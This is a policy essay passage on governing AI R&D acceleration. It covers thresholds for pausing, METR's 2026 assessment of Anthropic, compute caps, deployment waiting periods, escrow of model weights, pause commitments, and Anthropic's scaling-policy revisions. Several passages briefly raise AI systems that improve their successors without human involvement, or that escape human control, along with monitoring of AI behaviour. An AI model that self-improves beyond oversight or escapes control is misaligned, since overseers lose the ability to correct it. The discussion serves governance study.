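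Measuring AI's effect by the amount of code written is no easier. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR inferred that coding tools alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive, but some of his colleagues disagreed. If researchers had spent half their time coding, and each piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only have doubled their useful output. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that either the amount of other work per piece of code can change or much of the extra code adds little.

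### The arithmetic of delay

Any measurement takes time, and AI research continues in the meantime. If research runs at s times its former pace, the parties take d months to detect that they have crossed the threshold and c months to convene, then the progress that passes before the pause begins is

s × (d + c)

in months of progress at the former pace. With research at four times its former pace, two months to detect the threshold and one to convene, that is 4 × 3 = 12 months. If the pause starts automatically on detection and the delegates travel while it is in force, it is 4 × 2 = 8 months.

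| Pace of research | Two months to detect, one to convene | Two months to detect, automatic start | Two weeks to detect, automatic start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.5 months | 3 months | 0.75 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 4 times | 12 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 10 times | 30 months | 20 months | 5 months |
| 30 times | 90 months | 60 months | 15 months |

These figures assume a steady pace. If the pace started at twice the old rate and doubled every two months, a three-month delay would allow as much progress as about ten and a half months at the old rate, instead of six.

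Delay also helps the front-runner. Suppose it starts six months ahead and now moves four times as fast as a rival still working at the former pace. If detection and convening take three months, the front-runner makes twelve months of progress and the rival makes three, so the lead grows to fifteen months. With an automatic start, the lead grows to twelve months. Either way, the lead is larger when the delegates meet than it was when their governments signed.

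MacAskill considers the objection that a one-month convention would help only at middling speeds of AI progress, because ordinary politics could cope with a slow acceleration and a very fast one would be far advanced before anyone met. The arithmetic partly supports this. If the threshold comes twelve months of progress, at the old pace, before one country dominates, the slower procedure works only when research runs at less than four times that pace. An automatic start raises the limit to six times, and if the parties could also detect the threshold in two weeks, it would rise to 24 times. The range of speeds at which a convention would help therefore depends heavily on the terms of the agreement.

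The objection is weak if progress speeds up only slightly. At 1.5 times the old pace, those twelve months of progress would take eight months, and many treaties take longer than that to negotiate. MacAskill adds that calling the convention would do little harm if the acceleration turned out to be slow.

If a takeoff lasted only days or weeks, any procedure that waits for measurements would fail. MacAskill thinks such a fast takeoff is very unlikely. To guard against it, governments would have to set the threshold earlier or let forecasts trigger the pause.

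### Anthropic reaches its threshold

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and METR had to decide whether a real acceleration had crossed a threshold of this kind. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. During the same period Amodei publicly urged the industry to slow down, Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

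METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On that index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than others.

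Whether an estimate of 1.9 meets a threshold of 2 depends on the standard of proof. If the agreement had required a best estimate of at least 2, the pause would not have started. If it had required 95% confidence, the pause would have had to wait until the bottom of the interval rose from 1.5 to 2. If it had required only that a doubling be plausible, the pause would already have started. An agreement that sets a threshold without a standard of proof leaves the parties to argue about the standard while research continues.

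They might also argue about how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From that guess, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the AI Futures Project, that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is enough for Anthropic's rule, which requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling, but it would not meet a rule that required AI to double the pace by itself.

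Outsiders could check little of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The published scores also understate what insiders knew. Mowshowitz observed that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once without lastingly changing pace. Unreleased models made the acceleration clear. Parties to a treaty that relied on public models would therefore detect the threshold late, while relying on internal data would require China to trust evidence it couldn't see.

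*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the statements Anthropic made in documents for its planned sale of shares to the public. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before. On November 10 it announced that it had met its threshold, basing this judgement on the general pace of its progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on its observations of current ones. The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document concluding that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company called that assessment uncertain. The two judgements are compatible because one concerned a single model and the other concerned the trend.

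Relying on forecasts makes sense when measurements lag. By the time faster progress shows up in a model's scores, its developers have finished the research that produced it and are working on its successors. But a forecast is harder to check than a score. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts.

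Anthropic may have crossed the threshold some time before the announcement. METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company had crossed it by July 15, although it agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of that date were low. The unpublished version of Anthropic's report implied a speed-up of 1.97, according to Zinner, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold. If it had crossed by July 15, the announcement came 118 days later. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for progress that would previously have taken nearly eight months.

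Meeting the threshold did not start a pause. Under its policy, Anthropic planned to:

- pursue ambitious research on securing its systems against the most capable attackers;
- record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by staff or by AI systems;
- assess its models' values and behaviour more systematically;
- improve its own search for ways around its safeguards;
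- publish its progress and findings, subject to outside review.

The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic said it could not promise to follow them alone. It promised to delay development only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, and only for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. It remained free to pause in other circumstances. In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

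The time left for a wider agreement may be short. Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Their threshold resembles the first case in Anthropic's definition. A government that waited for AI to reach it before calling a convention could miss the most useful moment for a pause.

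### False alarms and thresholds that never arrive

Progress can speed up without an intelligence explosion. Anthropic, for example, was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the acceleration of 2025. A rule based only on pace could start the clock because a company spent more on chips, even if the progress was not self-sustaining. Requiring evidence of the cause would filter out some of these cases, but it takes time and gives the company that holds the data more room to argue. The cause also matters less than it might seem to an agreement meant to buy time, because fast progress leaves governments less time to decide whatever is behind it. Knowing the cause mainly helps them predict whether the fast progress will last.

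How sure the parties should be before starting a pause depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that a needless one-month pause does one unit of harm, and that failing to pause before a real intelligence explosion does nine. Pausing is then worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 10%. But if governments always paused at that threshold, up to nine alarms in ten could be false. Bostrom warns that people who think the first pause was pointless may refuse the one they need, and his warning would apply after two or three false alarms.

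Setting thresholds in stages would reduce this problem. Anthropic's policy allows for earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties attached. An international agreement could likewise admit inspectors, choose delegates and begin drafting when the best estimate reached 1.5 times the old pace. At twice the old pace, the pause would start automatically, and the panel could lift it within two weeks if the evidence did not hold up. A false alarm at the first stage would lead to some unnecessary meetings, while one at the second would halt training for two weeks. If the alarm were real, nobody would have to wait a month for delegates, because they would already be in place.

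AI might also never cross a threshold. That would be good news if it meant that AI research never accelerated dangerously, though the parties would have prepared for a convention they didn't need. The greater risk is that officials keep waiting for a dramatic event while gradual harms accumulate below the threshold. MacAskill answers that his plan doesn't stop governments from regulating those harms earlier. A fixed meeting date would offer more assurance. If AI hadn't crossed a threshold after three years, for example, the delegates could meet anyway, without a pause, to decide whether they had chosen the wrong thresholds.

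A bad definition can hide the fact that a threshold has been met. If the parties compared each year's progress with the previous year's, a pace that rose by half every year would never count as a doubling, though after three years it would be almost 3.4 times its starting rate. Anthropic avoids this by measuring against progress from before AI contributed much. A developer could still withhold the figures needed to tell whether the threshold has been met, or keep calling the evidence inconclusive. The panel could counter this by publishing a verdict every quarter and treating the threshold as met whenever a developer refused to show it the relevant data.

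## Choosing what to stop, slow or hold in escrow

When a panel declares that AI has crossed the threshold, developers need to know exactly which work to stop. An AI company trains new models, runs many smaller experiments, uses its finished models to speed up both, and sells customers access to its models. If an agreement stops only one of these activities, the company can move its staff and chips to the others, so a six-week pause may delay dangerous AI by much less than six weeks.

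### Halting training

A halt to training forbids developers from starting runs above a certain size, but they can still sell existing models. They can also keep looking for better algorithms and building data centres, unless the agreement covers research and construction as well.

Anthropic has tried something similar on a small scale. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It used the delay of at least six weeks to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by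 only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, so they could start the run with better methods than they had in November.

A longer halt has the same weakness and adds a danger when it ends. Suppose an agreement stops all large training runs for a year, while chip factories keep working, the computing power available to each developer triples, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The first run after the halt could then have nine times the effective computing power of the last run before it. Without the halt, developers might have trained a model every four months, each with about twice the effective computing power of the one before. Testers would then have had three chances, instead of one, to notice a dangerous ability while it was still weak.

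The halt would also provide less than a year of delay for most purposes. A run planned for the second month would wait ten or eleven months, but one planned for the twelfth would wait only a few weeks. The actual delay would be somewhat longer, because developers would have learned from the skipped models and used them in their research. Still, a halt that leaves research and chip production alone would delay the next few models much more than later ones.

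Negotiators could avoid the jump by restarting in steps. If they let the largest permitted run grow by 44% every four months, and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective computing power would double every four months, as it did before the halt. Developers would stay a full year behind the old trend. But in the meantime, anyone who broke the agreement could use the spare chips to train a far larger model than anyone else had. A limit on new chips would remove that temptation, but it would be much more costly for industries that need the chips for other work.

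### Limiting the pace of research

A speed limit lets research continue but keeps AI from accelerating it beyond a certain rate. Suppose that a dangerous capability is two years of work away at today's pace. If AI makes research four times as fast, developers will reach it in six months. Under a limit of twice today's pace they would need twelve, so the limit buys six months. In general, if w months of work remain, research would otherwise run at s times today's pace, and the limit is L times today's pace, the limit buys

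w/L − w/s

months. The gain is larger when the limit prevents a greater acceleration. If research would otherwise run at 24 times today's pace, developers would need only one month, and the limit would buy eleven. It could never buy more than twelve in this example, because developers could finish the work in a year without breaking it. If research never exceeded twice today's pace, the limit would cost nothing.

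No agency can directly set the pace of research, and METR's estimate for Anthropic shows that measurements of that pace are rough. Workable proposals therefore restrict researchers' computing power or the AI models that help them.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of computing power that a company may spend on making models more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. An independent auditor would check the published totals. In one illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and other research from 4% to 11%. The cap should be easier to accept than a halt because the chips stay busy and customers get more service.

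Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. But a percentage cap weakens as companies grow. If a company's total computing power tripled every year, then after about 16 months 15% of it would be as much computing power as the original 64%. An agreement that needed to last longer would have to lower the percentage each year or fix the cap as an absolute amount.

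Sorting the jobs is also difficult, because teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This closes a loophole, but it puts some valuable safety work under the cap.

Some of the benefit of a slowdown may not require slowing capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compared taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a plan that took computing power from customers and used it early cut the chance to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best plan tested that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better. These results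 depend on how productive safety research is and on a limit to how much service customers can lose. Even so, they suggest that an agreement should specify what the freed chips will be used for, as well as what they must stop doing.

### Making new models wait

Amodei proposes slowing the use of AI in AI research. He rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His essay outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

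The speed limit has to distinguish ordinary from dangerous uses of AI. For years, companies have used models to filter data or make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other extreme, a future model could build its successor, which would build another, without any person intervening or understanding the work. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow this. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which nobody may use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially.

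The wait limits how often the cycle can repeat. With a 60-day wait, at most six generations a year could help build their successors, however quickly the company trained them. A 90-day wait would allow four. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI has sped up everything else. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

During a waiting period, research continues with the previous model, which may be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that this makes the waiting period much less effective at slowing progress. The delay they estimate is longer than 60 days because each late model also delays the ones it would have helped to build. But it is far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

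Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei says that even a wait this short stops a new model from starting immediately on the next generation, and that the company may lengthen it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six generations remain before AI is beyond control, the waits would total only 84 days, even if no research happened during them.

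| Restraint | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
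| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates for waiting periods agree fairly well, but they all come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement. A rule that covered only significantly better models would let a company advance in steps too small to trigger the wait.

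The compute cap slows research from the first day, while the deployment lag matters more as AI does more of the research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) therefore recommends combining them if that is politically feasible. It also describes a freeze, under which researchers could not use models above a fixed level of ability. A freeze would not wear off after 60 days, but somebody would have to decide when to lift it.

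Amodei would also block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would focus the restraint on the most dangerous models. However, an official would have to judge whether each model was safe enough, whereas an auditor can check a 15% cap without making that judgement. Lifland expects such judgements to be contested because the science of measuring AI risk is so poor.

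### Keeping the best model from its maker

In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2026) suggested a simpler rule. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could use it that way. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, and that no company could gain a dangerous amount of power. He doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but he argued that a company that does should begin by restricting its own use of its best model.

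The frontier would probably keep advancing. The leader's researchers could still use older models, and its rivals would use the best model to catch up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and works at today's pace, while a rival with access to the better model works twice as fast. The rival would catch up after six months, during which the leader would have made six months of progress. When the rival moved ahead, the ban would apply to it instead, and the former leader could use the new best model to overtake it again.

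Howard's rule would therefore do more to narrow the gap between companies than to gain time. A smaller gap would keep the leader willing to bargain, but it would leave less time for safety work if negotiations failed. The rule would also reward a company for keeping its best model secret, since nobody could rank a secret model first.

### Delaying release

Delaying a model's release prevents the public from using it while its developer keeps using it. This can give software companies time to fix weaknesses before criminals can use the model to find them. But it does little to stop an intelligence explosion, which would happen inside AI companies. A delay might even bring one closer if chips that would have served customers were used for research instead.

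Adam Yedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on a leaked investment letter. According to the letter, Anthropic accounted for an estimated one-third or so of all use of its model Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year, and more than 70% of the company's computing power went to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen if companies follow their incentives.

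He would therefore start Amodei's waiting period only when a company releases the model to the public. If the company doesn't trust its safeguards to stop a user from doing harm, he argues, it certainly shouldn't trust the model to help build its successor. Waiting until release would give outsiders 60 days to examine every model before it did that riskier work. But it would push companies to release models that could help people attack computer networks or make weapons. Yedidia supports the idea but doubts that a trouble-free release would show a model was safe to use on its successors. Starting the waiting period when independent testers received full access would keep much of the benefit with less risk to the public.

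### Postponing only what nobody can undo

An agreement could also allow AI research to continue but forbid certain irreversible uses of AI. A ban on launching probes to other stars, for example, would require almost no sacrifice today because nobody can build them, but it would not provide more time to make AI safer.

Existing law covers only part of the problem. The Secure World Foundation's *Ensuring US Leadership in Space Exploration and Development* explains that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from annexing the Moon or any other celestial body. But the treaty also lets everyone explore and use them. Since 2016, international discussions have moved towards the view that countries may use space resources, but they haven't settled how to regulate that use. A company could therefore build a vast industry in space without claiming to own the ground beneath it.

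The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further and requires an international regime to manage the Moon's resources and share them among all countries, according to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*. Its parties promised to set up that regime when mining was about to become feasible, so the agreement itself postponed a decision until a threshold was reached. No major space power has ratified it. A ban signed while mining and settlement are still distant would have the same weakness if the countries most able to break it didn't join.

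Even a ban that every country signed would depend on a balance of power. If AI research continued at full speed, one country could become strong enough to ignore the ban before the others had decided anything. A narrow ban is therefore safest alongside some limit on AI itself.

### What escrow would involve

Sometimes a dangerous capability already exists when an agreement takes effect. Escrow would put it out of use without destroying it.

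Software companies have long used a version of this. A bank that relies on a small supplier's program may worry that the supplier will go bankrupt and leave nobody able to repair the program. The supplier doesn't want to hand over its source code, the human-readable instructions that would let the bank copy the product. So it deposits the code with a neutral agent, under a contract listing the events that would release it to the bank, such as insolvency or a failure to maintain the program. If the bank reports such an event, the supplier typically has a short time to object, and an arbitrator or court settles any dispute. The bank can also pay the agent to check that the deposit is complete and current, because old or missing code would be useless in an emergency.

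The supplier keeps its own copy and goes on using it. An AI developer would have to give up the use of its deposit, which is much harder to arrange. Three things could go into escrow:

- **Model weights.** The developer could encrypt the file, deposit the key and delete every other copy. Inspectors would then have to satisfy themselves that no hidden copy remained. The developer could also train an equivalent model from the same data, so without a halt to training, escrow would buy only the time that this took.
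- **Methods.** A company could deposit the details of a new training technique, but its researchers would still remember them. The deposit would mainly keep the technique from spreading to people who didn't already know it.
- **Findings.** A weakness in a widely used security system may take only a few pages to describe. Other developers could find it with similar models, so secrecy might last only as long as the company's lead. If the next developer were six months behind, defenders would have roughly six months to repair the weakness.

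Escrow therefore works best for weights, but the parties would still have to choose a holder they trusted. A company that held its own deposit could use it if competition became intense. A government could use the model for spying or war. A new international body would be an obvious target for thieves, especially if it held every leading company's weights.

Cryptographers can reduce the risk by splitting the key into shares so that nobody can open the deposit alone. Suppose there are five holders. Each has a 10% chance of losing its share to thieves and a 10% chance of refusing to help when the agreed conditions for release have been met. If these events are independent, the results are:

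| Shares needed | Chance that thieves can open the deposit | Chance that a justified release fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 10% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring more shares makes theft harder but lets a smaller group of holders block a release. Requiring three of five shares looks like a good compromise here, although the United States and China might each insist on a veto. The figures are too optimistic if one hacking tool could steal shares from several holders at once. Splitting the key offers no protection once the holders have combined their shares to run the model, which they may need to do to find out whether it is safe. They could limit this risk by running it only for approved tests, inside a facility with no outside connections.

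The release conditions should follow from the reason for the deposit. If the parties feared that a model might escape human control, they could release it after it passed agreed safety tests. If they feared cyberattacks, they could wait until software companies had repaired the weaknesses it could exploit. They might also release it once another developer had an equivalent model, since keeping it locked would then achieve little. But that rule would let any country force a release by building its own version. The parties would need to decide in advance what happens if the holders can't agree, or the deposit could stay locked indefinitely.

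Recent cases of withholding lack most of these features. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair software weaknesses. Anthropic chose the recipients, kept the weights and could change the terms. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, but the findings remained with the companies. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one, again on its own authority. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June, an outsider controlled their return, but no agreement had set the conditions beforehand.

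### A long halt or a steady slowdown

Advocates of delay disagree about whether to stop for a long time or keep advancing slowly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, argues for what he calls capability restraint. If new generations of AI arrive before people know how to make them safe, people need a way to delay them. AI can help with the safety research, but the research still takes time. Carlsmith therefore wants governments to develop the means to slow or stop AI before they know whether they will need it.

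A cautious developer acting alone can either "burn a lead", slowing down while it is still ahead, or drop out of the race and let others pass. Burning a lead gives it only as much time as the lead allows, and dropping out leaves the remaining developers as dangerous as before. But a lead may last longer than it appears. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to learn from and fewer advances to steal.

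Restraint by several countries could last longer, and Carlsmith thinks it may be easier to reach than people assume. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You would want to rush if you expected your rival to. But if you expected it to hold back, rushing would raise the danger from 10% to 50%, and few gains could justify that. So either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each side expects of the other. This reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger.

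Carlsmith also worries that countries strong enough to enforce a worldwide restraint might gain too much power over everyone else, or might lose ground to authoritarian rivals. He adds that a badly planned restraint could produce a political backlash, or delay progress that then arrives faster than society can adapt to it. He thinks an agreement should let safety research continue and include a way to approve systems that are safe enough, and a total shutdown would do neither. Leicht makes a related criticism in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). He argues that it would be a blunder to halt progress and then resume it from a worse position, whereas pacing lets governments speed up or slow down as their defences allow.

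The most detailed plan for a steady slowdown is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. They make all AI research public, which lets dozens of companies catch up and each country see what the others are doing. The companies advance slowly together until they build superintelligence in 2040. Each side can destroy the other's data centres if the deal fails. Officials try to make larger training runs the main source of progress, because they can count chips more easily than they can control ideas.

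The AI Futures Project contrasts Plan A with a long shutdown, which it calls Plan S. Supporters of Plan A share Bostrom's view that safety researchers need capable systems to study, and they add that a deal might collapse before a long shutdown produced much. Critics think AI capable of the hardest safety research would already be too dangerous to use. They also fear that public research would reveal a way to build superintelligence on so few chips that inspectors might never find them.

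The timing of a deal's collapse could matter as much as its likelihood. Suppose that superintelligence is two years of work away and that the parties want to delay it for ten years. They could stop for eight years and then work at today's pace for two, or work at a fifth of today's pace throughout. If the deal collapsed after five years and everyone returned to today's pace, superintelligence would still be two years away under the halt, but only one year away under the slowdown. The slowdown, however, would have given researchers five years to study steadily more capable systems. If chips piled up during the halt and let developers work twice as fast afterwards, superintelligence would be only one year away under the halt too.

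A halt therefore makes more sense if the parties can also limit the stock of chips, and a slowdown makes more sense if safety research depends on studying stronger models. The parties could also halt first and then resume slowly. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time for talks with China. If the talks succeeded, development would continue slowly under an agreement. If they failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing.

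In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues that companies should also prepare for a future in which no worldwide pause is possible. Those that took safety seriously would agree to stop together shortly before superintelligence, for as long as their lead over the next developer allowed, and use the time to do safety research with the most advanced systems available. He calls this dangerous, and it would work only if the companies judged correctly how close they were to superintelligence and how far ahead they were of other developers. If they stopped for three months because they misjudged a two-month lead, a less careful developer would reach superintelligence first.

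## Making competing companies keep the promise

Alexander's plan would fail if a company that had promised to stop kept going. A company gives up almost nothing by signing such a promise while the threshold is far away. Once AI crosses it, the leading company may be months from a system worth trillions of dollars, and pausing could let a rival build it first. Even a company that signed in good faith might then decide to keep going.

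### Why a sincere promise can fail

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that looks best today no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out, even if nobody has learned anything new. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. Even if the announcement is sincere, people build anyway, because they know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building dams to letting them flood.

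An AI company that promises to pause is in a similar position. The promise immediately earns it trust from staff, customers and regulators. By the time AI crosses the threshold, the company has already had those benefits, and only the downsides of pausing remain. Rivals who foresee this have little reason to slow down in return.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up the freedom to change their minds. He pointed out that companies benefit from their legal right to be sued, because few people would lend money to a company that no court could force to repay it. Similarly, an AI company could more easily persuade its rivals to pause if they could sue it for breaking its own promise to pause.

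Competition strengthens the temptation to break the promise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two equally matched companies must each decide whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a reward of 6. If both race, each gets only 2, because they spend more and run a higher risk of disaster. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 10 and the other gets nothing. A company therefore does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of nothing if the rival races. So both race and each gets 2, though both would prefer 6.

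They can escape if they face the same choice every month. Suppose each company holds back until the other races, and after that races forever. A company that keeps its promise gets 6 every month, while one that breaks it gets 10 once and 2 a month from then on. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit that will arrive next month. It is lower if the company is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will last. Keeping the promise pays when

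R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these numbers, δ must be at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. Most companies are easily that patient. But if the prize for racing alone rises to 50, δ must be at least 44/48, or about 0.92. A company with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep its promise until the prize passed 42 and then break it, even if its managers were just as honest and patient as before.

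The money at stake has been growing. In June 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion. By the end of September, the company had laid out a path to more than $2 trillion in a leaked prospectus, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The companies' position may be worse than the formula implies. A company that built superintelligence first might never need its rivals' cooperation again, so their threat to race next month wouldn't deter it. There are also more than two companies, and if each of six had an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all six would keep it would be only 53%. But executives who believed that racing could kill everyone would not value winning at 50. As in Carlsmith's example, they might prefer to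 hold back as long as they expected others to.

An agreement can also change the payoffs by penalizing companies that break it. A penalty of 8 that was sure to be collected would cut the prize from 50 to 42, which is just enough to make the company with a discount factor of 0.9 keep its promise. If the other parties had only an even chance of collecting the penalty, it would have to be 16.

### Coordinated pausing

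Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
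3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that started the pause.

There was already support for the principle. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Getting companies to do it is harder, so the scheme comes in four versions:

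| Version | What holds a company to its promise | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and outside researchers | Money or prestige may outweigh criticism |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers, with penalties | The other developers | A company can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Companies may not trust one auditor with so much power |
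| Required pausing | The law | A regulator that can impose fines | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor best balanced usefulness and realism. They also thought the law should eventually require pausing, and suggested tying penalties to revenue so that a company couldn't treat them as a minor business expense. Cloud providers could also refuse computing power to a developer that kept working during a pause.

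Companies could abuse the scheme by falsely reporting a dangerous capability. A front-runner might do this to stop its rivals, and a company that is behind might do it to catch up. Publishing the tests and protecting whistleblowers would make such false reports harder.

Companies mostly wrote their own policies instead. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 others had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. These frameworks most resemble the voluntary version, although they later influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

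### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level.

The commitment always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the commitment widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said that if it lowered them, it would also invest in persuading the US government to regulate.

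The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records a series of revisions:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a broader argument that a model was far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict |
| March 2025 | Dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | The commitment added needless complexity |
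| May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider, such as employees working for a foreign state, from the threats that its security had to withstand | The models' abilities did not yet warrant such protection |
| February 2026 | Removed the commitment to pause and turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry | A company that paused alone could make the world less safe |

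Most of these revisions are defensible on their own, but in several, Anthropic's own judgement replaced a rule that outsiders could check.

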